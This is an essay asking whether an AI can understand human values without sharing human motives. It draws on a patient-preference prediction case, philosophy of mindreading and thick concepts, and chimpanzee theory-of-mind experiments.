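# Does reliable understanding of human values require sharing human motivation?

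## What the question asks and what would answer it

People usually have a lot in common with those whose values they are trying to understand, including experience of pain, a desire for approval and a dislike of ridicule. Philosophers and psychologists have long disputed how much people's understanding of each other depends on these shared motives. The dispute now matters in practice because engineers are building AI systems that must judge what people want but that, as far as anyone knows, don't feel pain or shame. Whether designers must give these systems something like human motives depends on whether the systems can understand human values without them.

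Suppose a retired music teacher has had a severe stroke and can no longer speak or follow a conversation. An operation would probably keep him alive, but other people would have to feed and wash him for the rest of his life. The hospital gives a language model (an AI system that learns to produce text from large amounts of human writing) his emails, his letters to his daughter and an interview he once gave about his own father's last years, and asks it whether he would want the operation. The model has never felt pain or needed a stranger's help in the bathroom.

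The case goes only slightly beyond existing work. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) defends a proposal to adapt a language model to one patient's own data so that it can predict that patient's choices. In many countries, the relative or friend who decides for an incapacitated patient must try to decide as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgement. Relatives often get this wrong. A prototype that uses somewhat different machine-learning methods has reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, which its developers describe as on par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. The relatives presumably have all the ordinary human drives, so sharing those drives, even if it helps, does not guarantee a right answer.

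### Three things "understanding" can mean

In the thinnest sense, understanding someone's values means predicting what they want and approve of. The accuracy figure measures this by comparing predictions with the answers people give to hypothetical medical scenarios while they can still answer for themselves. Earp and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model, personalised with interview data, predicted a wide range of preferences, attitudes and values with about 85% accuracy. That is close to how consistently people repeat their own answers two weeks later.

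Judging new cases as the person would on reflection is harder. Suppose the teacher once told his daughter, after a bad hospital visit, that he never wanted to end up on a machine. If someone explained the situation to him, he might well say that his remark didn't cover a ventilator he needs for four days. The model has to work out what he was objecting to. It could have been the dependence, the indignity or the burden on his daughter, and his words alone may not settle it. Nobody can fully check the model's judgment either, because, as Earp and colleagues concede, the patient cannot answer, and a patient who recovers may have changed their mind.

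Understanding can also include caring about the result. Someone who says "she really understands me" usually means that she cares what happens. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides substituted judgement into a counterfactual question, what the patient would have decided, and a normative claim, that this is the ethical choice. A system could answer the counterfactual question very well without caring about the result. Similarly, a swindler who had studied the teacher for months might predict his wishes better than his daughter does.

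Starke and Jox, who later helped to build the prototype, objected that a personalised model could not understand the reasoning behind a patient's preferences. Earp and colleagues reply that this depends on what "understand" means. Many theorists allow that a computer can understand a process of reasoning without being conscious. If understanding means subjectively "grasping" how things fit together, language models probably lack it. But this felt grasp is separate from prediction, reflective judgement and care, and one would need an argument to show that any of them depends on it.

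### Drives, mindreading and empathy

A drive is an innate source of reward or aversion, such as hunger, fear, or the distress that many people feel at another's distress. An agent's motivational architecture consists of its innate drives and reward signals and the way they shape what it comes to want. A child with a drive for approval who grows up in a fishing village may come to want to be good at mending nets, while in a conservatoire the same child might have wanted to play in tune. Two agents can therefore have the same architecture and want different things. Sharing human motivation in this sense means having the same architecture as humans, which does not require agreeing with their opinions.

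Mindreading means attributing mental states, such as goals, knowledge, beliefs and feelings, to others to predict or explain their behavior. It is also called theory of mind, a term that *At the heart of human communication* (Bambini and Lecce, 2025) traces to Premack and Woodruff's 1978 work on chimpanzees. Researchers usually measure it in young children with the false-belief task. In the version described in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025), Sally leaves a sandwich on the table and goes out, and Anne moves it under the couch. A child who expects Sally to look on the table attributes to her a belief that the child knows is false.

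Psychologists disagree about how people infer each other's mental states, and the answer affects whether understanding requires shared motivation. Hu and colleagues list several accounts. People may hold something like a theory of how beliefs and desires cause actions, and use it to infer the cause of an action. They may simulate the other person with their own decision-making process. Or they may infer a mental state directly from visible features. If simulation is the right account, people use their own drives to understand others, and an agent without shame can't simulate it to work out whether somebody is ashamed. Lacking shame looks less serious on the theory account, because someone who has never felt it could in principle still learn how it works.

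Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, without necessarily feeling it. In an example from *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022), a passer-by can infer that a crying stranger is sad without feeling sad or caring. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* gives a more detached example, in which someone knows what depression is and that a woman has been diagnosed with it, and concludes that she feels sad. Affective empathy is having a feeling that matches another person's feeling or is caused by it, as when a guest at a funeral sees the widow's face and feels sad too. This broad definition includes the panic that spreads through a crowd, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats separately as emotional contagion because people in the crowd need not realise that the feeling came from others.

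Affective empathy is easily confused with sympathy, or concern for another's welfare. Sympathy may not require a matching feeling; the Stanford entry allows that a detached recognition of the other's suffering might be enough. Strong feeling can also interfere with concern, because an observer overwhelmed by another's pain may become preoccupied with relieving their own distress.

### Three readings of "requires"

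On the strict reading, an agent without the shared drives has no real understanding of human values. The language model's predictions about the music teacher would then be meaningless even when they happened to be correct, much like a parrot's remarks about the weather.

The more modest reliability reading is that an agent without the drives can understand human values well enough in familiar cases but goes wrong in unfamiliar ones, where its evidence runs out and a human would imagine how the thing would feel. Suppose surgeons could give the teacher an implant that restored his speech but now and then spoke aloud a thought he had meant to keep private. Archives contain few opinions about such a device, but most people can feel at once what would be awful about it. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, raises a related worry about personalised predictors: where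 a patient has left no relevant evidence, the model still produces plausible-sounding answers, which at best rest on patterns in the wider population. This worry is about missing data on an individual, and a human stranger with the same file would be guessing too. To support the reliability reading, one would have to show that the stranger guesses better than the model because of the drives the stranger shares with the patient.

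On the motivational reading, an agent can understand human values fully, in the sense of predicting and judging correctly, and still have no disposition to act on that understanding. Byrnes (2024) supports part of this in *Against empathy-by-default*, which disputes Beren Millidge's proposal that fellow feeling arises naturally in any brain that learns to predict reward. Millidge holds that such a brain represents "I am happy" and "someone else is happy" in similar ways, so the value it learns to put on its own happiness spills over to the other person's. Byrnes replies that tofu and feta look alike, yet an adult who likes tofu doesn't therefore like feta, because experience has taught them to distinguish the two. Similarly, a learner that tracks reward will soon notice that eating tofu fills its stomach and watching a friend eat it does not. Any spillover should therefore vanish early in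 life unless a specific evolved mechanism maintains it.

Byrnes reasons from how learning algorithms ought to behave and offers no experiment. One reader of the essay suggested that a very social animal might need no special mechanism, since the welfare of those around it would regularly predict its own. Byrnes answered that people readily drop other childhood habits once these stop being rewarding, and saw no reason why this one should survive. The answer seems sound for a learner that keeps updating, but how thoroughly human brains update such early associations is an empirical question. The smaller point that imagining oneself in another's place can serve any motive is harder to dispute, since torturers do it too.

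### What dissociations and correlations can show

A dissociation is a case in which one capacity is present and another is absent. A single clear case of someone who has A but lacks B refutes the claim that A strictly requires B.

Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza (2020), in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, used this logic against a popular theory that people recognise facial expressions quickly and accurately only by covertly imitating them. They compared 11 people with Moebius syndrome, a rare condition that causes facial paralysis from birth, with 25 highly educated young adults on five hard tasks. In one, a face showed an emotion for 150 milliseconds; in another, participants saw only the eyes; in a third, they had to tell real smiles from fake ones. To count as normal, a participant had to score no more than 0.85 standard deviations below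 the controls' average on every task. Nine of the eleven fell below that threshold at least once. The other two met it on every task, and their pattern of errors resembled the controls'. One of these two was among the most severely paralysed people in the group.

Most of the paralysed participants did worse on something, so averages alone would have suggested a different conclusion. But seven of the nine who fell short were equally weak, or weaker, at recognising whose face they were looking at or at hearing emotion in a voice, and imitating facial expressions is not supposed to help with either. Moebius syndrome often affects vision and perception too, which probably accounts for much of the difficulty. Correlations in general have this problem. If the more sociable primate species were the better mindreaders, both traits might follow from life in large groups, or closely related species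 might have inherited both from one ancestor. Such a pattern would be a reason to take seriously the idea that one trait depends on the other, but it could not establish that.

A dissociation also has limits as evidence. Vannuscorps and colleagues accept that most people may still use imitation, and that the two exceptional participants might have developed unusually good vision to compensate, though the similar errors make this unlikely. Their participants lacked facial movement but, as far as the study shows, had ordinary emotions, so the result does not settle whether someone who had never been afraid could recognise fear. Any human case calls for similar caution, because a person who lacks one drive still has most of the others, and may have lost the missing one only after years of learning with its help.

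Dissociations also bear differently on the three readings. Someone who reads other people accurately but is indifferent to them is evidence against the strict reading, but is expected on the motivational reading. An agent that lacked the relevant drives and still dependably acted on human values would refute the motivational reading. Only performance in unfamiliar cases can count against the reliability reading, however many ordinary tests an agent passes.

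### From evolved animals to trained machines

Much of the available evidence comes from apes, children and brain-injured adults, and it may not apply to a machine that learned from human records. Natural selection favors a capacity only when it helps an animal survive or reproduce. If mindreading gave a net benefit only to animals that already had some motive to cooperate, the two would occur together in nature even if neither was a component of the other. Engineers don't face this constraint. A language model can also learn from something no ape has had, an enormous written record in which people describe their pain and embarrassment and argue about what they owe one another. An ape's failure to understand something may therefore be weak evidence about what a machine could learn in another way.

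A machine's success on a test needs to be interpreted with the same care. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead is shown its reflection. If it touches its own forehead, that suggests it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot comes into view. The robot would pass without recognising anything, but the test would be just as good for children. Hu and colleagues therefore separate two questions about the human mapping *f* from an observed action to a mental state and the machine's mapping *f*′. The first is whether *f* and *f*′ give the same answers, and the second is whether they are the same computation. A lookup table and a schoolchild may agree on every product up to twelve times twelve, but the table has no entry for thirteen times twelve, which the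 child can work out. The reliability reading predicts trouble in unfamiliar cases like this.

### Two strategies for alignment

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people actually want from it. One strategy, brain-like motivation, would give an AI innate drives modelled on those behind human social and moral behaviour. Researchers would build these drives into its reward function, the rule that scores how good a learning agent's outcomes and thoughts are. They would probably leave out drives that lead to spite or a lust for power. The AI would then form its particular values through experience, roughly as a child does.

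In the other strategy, neutral modelling, an AI would learn an accurate model of human values without sharing the drives that produce them. It would learn from what people do, say and write, and its designers would find some other way to make it act on what it had learned. It would treat the music teacher's dread of dependence as a fact about him, much as his doctors treat his blood pressure.

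## Philosophical arguments for and against needing to share a value in order to grasp it

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone could learn of the music teacher's dread of dependence without sharing it, as a doctor can read a blood-pressure chart without having high blood pressure. Part of the dispute is about how people work out what others feel and want. The rest is about whether someone who doesn't hold a value can tell what it applies to.

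### Simulating another person

In 1986 the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal argued in separate articles that people understand others largely by simulating them. Alvin Goldman later developed this view, called simulation theory, in *Simulating Minds* (2006). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to know her opponent's next move. She imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, uses her own decision-making system to reach a decision from them, and attributes that decision to the opponent instead of acting on it. She needs no general knowledge of how people make decisions, because she uses her own decision-making as the model.

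Goldman divides the process into three stages. The simulator enters a pretend state, such as faint disgust or an imagined decision, then identifies the kind of state by introspection, and finally judges that the other person is in it. Gordon rejects the introspective step. On his account, someone who has imagined being Tom asks what is true as things look from Tom's position, and attributes the answer to Tom as a belief. Both versions start from the simulator's own mental processes, so both raise the same problem for a simulator whose processes differ from the other person's.

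Suppose that two years before his stroke the music teacher developed a slight tremor, and a former pupil asked him to play at her wedding. He loved playing and was fond of her. A simulator with no drive for approval takes on these feelings, along with his beliefs that she wants him there, that he will probably play some wrong notes, and that the guests will be polite. Its decision system weighs a pleasant afternoon against a few harmless wrong notes, so it predicts that he will accept. In fact he declined, because he couldn't bear to have a roomful of musicians hear the tremor in his playing. The simulator's inputs were all correct, but it processed them without the embarrassment a human simulator would have felt.

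The simulator could add a pretend desire not to be heard playing badly, which would fix this case. But it would have to know to include that desire, roughly how strong it was, and that it would have been weaker in front of a class of seven-year-olds. An agent that lacks the drive can't get that knowledge from simulation.

Having the drive does not guarantee accuracy either. Simulation theorists hold that people begin by attributing their own states to others and adjust when they notice a relevant difference. Adjusting means holding back one's own preferences, which takes effort, so the theory predicts egocentric errors. For example, a voter who finds one candidate the obvious choice has to work quite hard to imagine being an acquaintance who prefers the other. This may help explain why relatives so often mispredict what a patient would choose.

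Some simulation may happen without deliberate imagining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2003 brain-imaging study by Wicker and colleagues, in which participants watched videos of disgusted faces and later inhaled foul smells. The left anterior insula responded preferentially to both. Goldman takes such results to mean that people recognise disgust partly by undergoing a little of it, in which case an agent without disgust could not recognise it in this way. But the scans show only that recognising disgust and undergoing it go together. In the parallel case of watching someone act, critics have suggested that the observer's brain mirrors the action after the observer has understood it. People born unable to feel pain offer a more direct test of whether recognising a feeling requires the capacity to have it.

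### Knowing how people work

Theory-theorists, who defend the rival account, think that people understand each other by using a mostly tacit theory of the mind. One of its principles might be that if someone wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about, then other things being equal they will do it. Some theory-theorists believe that children acquire this knowledge much as scientists do, by forming and revising hypotheses, while others think that much of it is innate. Stich and Nichols compared the two accounts to two ways of predicting how an aeroplane will behave in bad weather. An engineer can calculate from the specifications and the laws of aerodynamics, or build a model and test it. The first method doesn't require anything that resembles the aeroplane. Similarly, an agent that had read enough musicians' memoirs could learn that ageing performers often refuse to be heard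 past their best, without sharing their motives.

Exceptions are harder to handle with rules alone. Suppose someone knows that little Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar. If he has just found one, they can infer that he is happy without simulating anything. But if he found it in the coat of his father, who died last month, most people would hesitate to apply the rule. The Stanford entry suggests that people catch such exceptions by imagining themselves in Jimmy's situation, so they use simulation to check a rule even when they seem only to be following it. This is a good argument for the reliability reading. However, a large enough body of knowledge would include a great deal about grief and what can trigger it, and the argument doesn't show where such knowledge would stop being enough.

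Daniel Dennett objected in 1987 that simulating another person still relies on a theory of how people work. If someone pretends to be a suspension bridge and wonders what will happen when the wind blows, the answer depends on how much physics they know. Heal and Goldman replied that this is true of bridges, but that two people are alike enough for one to simulate the other with their own mind, without a theory. Their reply implies that an AI very unlike a human could still simulate one, but would need a theory to guide it.

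Many philosophers now think that people use both knowledge and simulation to understand others. Nichols and Stich treat knowledge as central and simulation as a supplement, while Heal and Goldman do the reverse. Heal confines simulation to transitions that make sense as reasoning, as when someone who wants sushi and believes a certain restaurant serves it decides to phone the restaurant. She thinks that predicting how a drug will affect someone's mood requires information about the drug. Drives are hard to place in this division. The teacher's step from fearing embarrassment to declining the invitation is ordinary reasoning, but his fear of an audience looks more like the effect of a drug. Heal's view therefore seems to let an agent without shame look up when people feel it and then simulate what they do about it.

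Gordon also defends something close to the strict reading. He argues that seeing something as having a mind means seeing it as another "I", a being in whose place one could imagine oneself. If so, an agent incapable of simulation could never think of anyone as having a mind. According to the Stanford entry, this would probably make little difference to mindreading in practice, since such an agent might still explain people's behaviour, predict it and coordinate with them using a theory of internal states. Gordon's argument also concerns the capacity to simulate at all, which an agent might have even if it lacked shame or fear.

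### McDowell's outsider

John McDowell raised a different difficulty, about values, in "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981). It is clearest with what philosophers call thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, someone who calls Jane courageous praises her and describes her as willing to face risk. McDowell's opponents hold that such concepts can be separated into a description and an attitude. If so, as Croom notes in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*, a person could master the descriptive part without making the evaluation.

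McDowell answered that the things a moral word applies to may have nothing in common that anyone could describe without evaluative terms. Philosophers now call this shapelessness. Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, quotes Margaret Little's examples of cruelty, which include kicking a dog and forgetting to invite someone to a party. A spinal tap hurts much more than missing a party, but the doctor who performs it isn't cruel.

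Simon Kirchin's example of kindness, which Väyrynen also quotes, can show how an outsider with no concern for anyone's welfare would struggle to use the word as other people do. A man shares his chocolate with a small girl who badly wants some, and people call this kind, so the outsider concludes that it is kind to give children what they want. Then another adult refuses her chocolate because it might rot her teeth, and people call that kind too. The outsider changes the rule to one about children's long-term health. The next day somebody has hurt the girl's feelings, and people now think it kinder to share despite the risk to her teeth, so the outsider adds an exception for unhappy children. But suppose an aunt then hands the sobbing girl a large bar of chocolate while smiling at the girl's father, who has just said no. Most people would see that the aunt is giving the chocolate to defy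 the father, but under the outsider's rule her gift is still kind.

The outsider can add a clause about spiting fathers, but on McDowell's view the list of clauses may never be complete. People who have the concept rely instead on sharing what Stanley Cavell, in a passage McDowell quotes, called "routes of interest and feeling". Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split into parts is committed to shapelessness, the claim that no non-evaluative category matches the concept. If one did, Roberts reasons, an outsider could learn to mimic the insiders without engaging with their evaluations, and this seems implausible.

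The argument relies heavily on this implausibility. McDowell claimed only that there *may* be no common feature, and Väyrynen finds no direct argument in the literature that there is none. Väyrynen also points out that the phenomenon is not limited to values. Nobody has managed to define "horse" or "red" in independent terms either, yet people can recognise a new horse without being fond of horses. So the lack of a definition of cruelty that avoids the word "cruel" does not show that a learner must care about cruelty. Another of Väyrynen's examples, "painful", supports this conclusion less well, because a person arguably must have felt pain to apply the word to new cases.

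### Williams's ethnographer

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams agreed with McDowell that an observer who ignored the point of a community's thick concepts could not pick up their use. But the observer can grasp that point in imagination without adopting the value. An ethnographer who thinks duelling is foolish may still learn which remarks will lead to a duel and which will pass as jokes. In *Internalism from the ethnographic stance* (2024), Queloz connects this sympathetic understanding with Williams's work on reasons for action. He describes the ethnographic stance as imagining one's way into other people's concepts and motives without endorsing them. In *Williams’s Debt to Wittgenstein*, Queloz and Krishnan trace Williams's anthropological interest in thick concepts to Wittgenstein.

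*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu, 2012) explains McDowell's position with a case that may fit Williams's better. An old man puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese onlooker would see filial piety, while a foreigner might watch several such performances, notice everything they had in common and still not know why the term applied. In the traditional Chinese story, the man plays the child so that his parents won't feel old. Once somebody explains this, the foreigner can see the point, and might well recognise the same virtue in a grown woman who phones her mother for a recipe she already knows by heart. The explanation supplied cultural knowledge that the foreigner lacked.

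But the foreigner also has parents and presumably doesn't look forward to getting old. The ethnographer at the dinner table has some pride, even if she would never fight for it. Both can imagine what it is like to hold an unfamiliar value because it draws on drives they already have. Williams's example is therefore good evidence that understanding a value doesn't require holding it, but weak evidence that an agent that has never had anything like pride could understand it.

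Williams's account of reasons also supports the motivational reading. He held that a person has a reason to do something only if they could reach that conclusion by sound deliberation from what already motivates them, which includes loyalties and patterns of emotional reaction as well as desires. On this account, the ethnographer may understand honour perfectly yet have no reason to defend her own. Queloz stresses that people seldom experience their own reasons in this way. Someone who believes that every human being deserves equal consideration does not think it true *because* she happens to care about it. An AI that modelled her belief as a mere preference would misunderstand her, and might predict that she would gladly take a pill to stop caring.

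### Whether there must be a pattern to learn

Jackson, Pettit and Smith, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), argue against shapelessness itself. People who have encountered a limited number of games can usually tell whether a new activity is a game. They must therefore, the paper argues, have learned something that games have in common, even if it is a long and very complex series of alternatives. The same should hold for "right" and "cruel".

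They add that words apply because of how things are. If someone opposes contraception because it is unnatural, it is fair to ask why they don't object to spectacles. A person may think it wrong to break a promise, change their mind on hearing that it saved a life, and change it back on hearing that many more people died as a result. Descriptive facts produce each change. If right actions had nothing descriptive in common, it would be incredible that people applied the word "right" to new cases so consistently.

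Tsu collects several replies. Jay Garfield objects that people, given their mental limits, could hardly learn an enormously complex pattern, and that somebody would have stated a simple one by now. Dancy, in *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), denies that learning from instances requires the kind of similarity Jackson and his co-authors have in mind. Tsu links Dancy's view to Eleanor Rosch's experiments, in which people identified robins as birds faster than they identified penguins. This suggests that they had learned what a typical bird is like, without necessarily finding a feature that all birds share. John Horty suggests that people learn rules of thumb, such as "birds fly", and also learn what defeats them.

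These replies may well refute the claim that there must be a common feature, but they give much less support to the claim that an outsider couldn't learn the word. Rosch's and Horty's accounts describe learning that seems to require no particular drives, and Garfield's objection depends on the limits of human learners, which a machine need not share.

The remaining reply, McDowell's own, is that cruel acts may belong together only because of how people react to them. But those reactions are also facts about the world, and an outsider could study them. Neutral modelling would then have to cover what makes people recoil as well as the acts themselves.

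A learner without human drives might still learn the wrong pattern from examples, because any finite set of examples fits many rules and the learner's own sense of similarity determines which one it follows. Wittgenstein imagined a pupil who adds two correctly up to 1000 and then continues 1004, 1008, convinced that he is still doing the same thing. McDowell used examples of this kind to argue that even arithmetic depends on inclinations that people acquire in training. With moral words, shared drives could supply part of the inclination. For example, two people who both hate being laughed at will tend to class a new form of mockery with the old ones. This argument assumes nothing about definitions, and it is the best support for the reliability reading. Whether enough examples can make up for a missing drive is an empirical question. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* uses simple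 neural networks that classify moral cases to question Dancy's suggestion that such networks could show how people make moral judgements without general standards. Language models' judgements of new moral cases are a much larger test.

### How much charity assumes

Donald Davidson approached the understanding of other minds by asking how an interpreter could make sense of a language that nobody has translated. Suppose a man says the same short sentence whenever it starts to rain. It may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that his ancestors are weeping, which he believes they do at such times. What he says depends on both what he means and what he believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, was to assume that the man is right about most things, by the interpreter's own standards, and to work out his meanings on that basis. Davidson thought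 that without a large background of agreement, the interpreter could not identify a disagreement.

David Lewis extended the principle of charity to desires in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). He imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what Karl believes, wants and means. Charity requires an interpretation on which Karl mostly believes and desires what he ought to. In the interpreters' opinion, he ought to believe and desire what they do, or perhaps what they would have believed and desired in his place.

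An AI without fear that imagines itself in Karl's place but keeps its own drives will conclude that Karl doesn't much mind the dark. If it instead imagines having Karl's body and innate drives, it only needs to know about them, not share them. Lewis was writing about human interpreters, for whom the difference seldom matters. The second approach seems more sensible for a machine, which can then assume that Karl resembles other people rather than itself.

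It would have to learn this, though, and humans may not have to. Frank Jackson argued in 1999 that simulation tacitly relies on a theory, because a simulator must assume that the other person is similar. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that salt dissolves because of its molecular structure, which requires no knowledge of chemistry, and that people can likewise benefit from being alike without believing that they are. An AI that isn't like them can't rely on similarity in this way, and would need accurate beliefs about where it differs. Charity thus requires a good deal of knowledge about human drives, but nothing in Davidson's or Lewis's reasoning shows that the interpreter must have those drives.

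### Unlike bodies and a common framework

*Bounded Alignment* (Minai, 2025) is more pessimistic about AI agents with general intelligence. Minai argues that people understand each other fairly easily because they share a biology, a bodily form and many experiences. They can even understand why a bee stings when someone swats at it, since they too fight back when attacked. Advanced AI agents might have no kinship ties, would not age and die as animals do, and could copy their own minds. Minai therefore expects that humans and these agents will typically lack a common framework for agreeing on values, much as humans and other animals lack one. Minai proposes making the agents more like living things, including giving them drives, and teaching them values in stages from the beginning.

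The worry has some force, since an agent that could restore itself from a backup might regard the music teacher's stroke as an inconvenience. But *Bounded Alignment* is a position paper that argues largely by analogy, and most of its examples concern humans trying to understand alien minds. The reverse task may be easier, because people have written so much about themselves. Minai fairly describes what language models get from such material as second-hand "book learning", but that doesn't settle how much they can understand from it. Understanding also differs from agreement. A zookeeper can know what frightens a bat and keep it healthy for years without sharing its preferences.

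### What the arguments predict

The philosophers seldom state their arguments as predictions about an agent that lacks some human drive, but most of the arguments imply one. If lacking a drive causes the agent to misunderstand human values, its errors should cluster where that drive affects what people want, and they should persist when the agent has plenty of information. Errors alone would be weak evidence, since a badly informed agent makes them too.

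| Argument | Prediction for an agent without the drive | Evidence against the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation theory | It misjudges people where the missing drive shapes their choices | It accurately judges a feeling it has never had |
| Theory-theory | It improves as its knowledge grows, whatever its drives | Errors about one feeling persist despite ample information |
| Hybrid views | It handles well-documented cases and misses unusual exceptions | It catches exceptions as often as people do |
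| McDowell | It repeats familiar uses of "kind" and goes astray on new kinds of case | It extends the word dependably without sharing the outlook |
| Williams | It can grasp a value it rejects, if it can imagine the value's point | Only people who hold a value can anticipate its use |
| Jackson, Pettit and Smith | It can learn the word from enough examples | A capable learner with ample examples still can't go on |
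| Davidson and Lewis | It misreads people when it takes them to be like itself | It interprets people well without assuming any likeness among them |
| Minai | It understands human values less well the more its body and capacities differ | A system with no body judges human values as well as people do |

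## Experiments on what apes understand about other minds

Chimpanzees and bonobos feel hunger, fear and rivalry much as people do, but they seldom inform or help one another unprompted. They are therefore a partial test of whether understanding others depends on sharing their motives. If an ape can work out what another sees or knows, that much mindreading doesn't require the full set of human cooperative motives.

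David Premack and Guy Woodruff began this research in 1978 by asking whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. They showed a chimpanzee called Sarah films of a person with a problem, such as bananas hanging out of reach, and she usually picked the photograph that showed the solution. Daniel Dennett replied that a convincing test has to be new to the animal, because otherwise it might only be repeating what had earned it a reward before.

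Chimpanzees did badly on most tests over the next two decades. *Do chimpanzees know what conspecifics know?* (Hare, Call and Tomasello, 2001) describes several of them (conspecifics are members of the same species). Chimpanzees that could beg from either of two people preferred one who was facing them to one who had turned her back. But they begged just as readily from a person with a bucket over her head as from one who could see them. When a person gazed at the container that held food, most chimpanzees ignored the hint. In a 1990 experiment, one group learned to ask for food from someone who had watched it being hidden instead of someone who hadn't, but only after scores of trials with feedback on each. A second group never learned to do this.

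In all these tests, a human communicated with a chimpanzee about food that one of them could have kept. Hare and colleagues point out that most chimpanzees probably never meet anyone who kindly shows them where such food is. So the animals may have understood seeing quite well but failed to realise that the person was trying to help.

### Competing for food

In *Chimpanzees know what conspecifics do and do not see* (2000), Hare, Call and colleagues therefore gave chimpanzees a reason to care what another chimpanzee could see. They put a subordinate and a dominant animal in rooms on either side of a third room, where an experimenter placed two pieces of food. Both animals could watch under their partly raised doors and see each other watching. When the doors opened fully, the dominant took nearly all the food it could see and reach.

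In the main test, one piece of food lay in the open and the other on the subordinate chimpanzee's side of a small barrier, where the dominant couldn't see it. The experimenters let the subordinate out slightly early, so that it had to choose before it knew which way the dominant would go. It went for the hidden piece much more often. Call (2001), in *Chimpanzee social cognition*, reports that this preference disappeared when the experimenters used a transparent barrier, although the animals had never encountered one while competing with another chimpanzee. So the subordinates weren't just drawn to food beside a barrier.

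The 2001 experiments tested whether subordinates also remember what a dominant has seen. An experimenter put fruit behind one of two cloth bags, always on the subordinate's side. The subordinate watched everything and then had to choose while the dominant's door was shut. In each test, the subordinate therefore saw the same scene when choosing, whatever the dominant had seen earlier.

| Test | What the subordinate saw | What the dominant saw | What the subordinate did |
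|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque barrier (2000) | Both pieces of food | Only the piece in the open | Took the hidden piece more often |
| Transparent barrier (2000) | Both pieces | Both pieces | Showed no preference |
| Uninformed rival (2001) | The experimenter hiding one piece | Nothing, because its door was closed | Got the food more often than when the dominant had watched |
| Misinformed rival (2001) | The experimenter hiding one piece, then moving it behind the other bag | Only the first hiding place | Got the food more often than when the dominant had watched the move |
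| Switched rival (2001) | One dominant watching the hiding, then another taking its place | Nothing, in the newcomer's case | Got the food more often than against the dominant that had watched |
| Two pieces (2001) | The experimenter hiding food behind both bags | Only one of the two hiding places | Showed no preference |

The samples were small but the results were consistent. Eight of the nine subordinates got more food against an uninformed dominant than against an informed one, and the ninth did equally well against both. The figures were the same for misinformed dominants. When the dominant had watched, some subordinates stayed in their own cage for the full 30 seconds and stared at the closed door opposite.

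Subordinates were bolder with misinformed dominants, which had watched the experimenter hide the fruit and missed only its move to the other bag, so fear of a dominant's glare during the hiding does not easily explain the result. Nor did the animals improve over the four sessions, as they would have if they were learning a trick. A sceptic can still suppose that they had learned some rule earlier in life, such as staying away from food that a dominant has faced. Tomasello and Call (2006), in *Do chimpanzees know what others see*, reply that this explanation needs a new rule for each new result, usually without evidence that the animals had the experiences needed to learn it.

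How much the subordinates understood is less clear. Call illustrates the problem with a juvenile chimpanzee that the primatologist Toshisada Nishida observed. The juvenile wanted to nurse, but his mother kept refusing him while she groomed an adult male. He then gestured and screamed as if a nearby adolescent had attacked him. He may just have learned that screaming in such situations gets him milk. Or he may have reasoned that his mother comforts him when somebody threatens him, and that he can nurse while she does. He was thinking about her mind in the full human sense only if he wanted her to *believe* that the adolescent had attacked him.

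Hare and colleagues favour the intermediate kind of explanation for their results. They suggest that a subordinate notices what the dominant sees during the hiding, then later "rewinds the tape" and acts as if the dominant were looking at that scene now. An animal that did this could outwit a rival in new situations even if it could not imagine how the same object looks from the rival's side.

The experiments show that animals can track what others have seen even if they have little of the human wish to cooperate, but not that they can do so without any shared motive. A subordinate also has to expect the dominant animal to want the banana, which the subordinate wants too. The subordinate never had to predict the behavior of a rival whose desire it didn't share.

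### Knowledge, ignorance and belief

Call and Tomasello (2008) reviewed thirty years of research and concluded that chimpanzees understand others in terms of perceptions and goals, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Kaminski, Call and Tomasello (2008) reached the same conclusion from an experiment. The food competition results are consistent with this conclusion. A dominant chimpanzee that is misinformed about where the fruit is will run to the wrong bag, so a subordinate that understood false beliefs should be bolder with it than with a dominant that doesn't know where the fruit is. According to The Open University's teaching material, the chimpanzees did not distinguish between the two.

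Alia Martin and Laurie Santos proposed in 2016 that primates represent only what they called awareness relations. On this account, an ape can represent that a rival is aware of where the banana is. When the rival isn't aware of it, the ape represents nothing about the rival's view of the banana and has no expectation about where the rival will go. A subordinate ape would then avoid food that the dominant knew about and try to get the rest, as the subordinates did. In 2020, Horschler, MacLean and Santos argued against the view that primates attribute beliefs to others. A year later, Phillips and colleagues argued that tracking what others know is more basic than tracking what they believe, in humans as well as in other primates.

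By then Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues had produced evidence on the other side. *Apes Understand That Some Things Are All in Your Head* (Duke Today, 2016) describes their 2016 study, which used an eye tracker to record where chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looked as they watched films. In one film, a man chased a figure in an ape suit, which hid in one of two haystacks and then ran off while he was away fetching a stick. When he came back to search, 30 apes looked at one of the haystacks, and 20 of them looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the figure to be. In a second film, the figure hid a stolen stone in one of two boxes, and 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box where the man would expect to find it. If the apes had looked at random, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in ten with the haystacks and one in sixty with the boxes.

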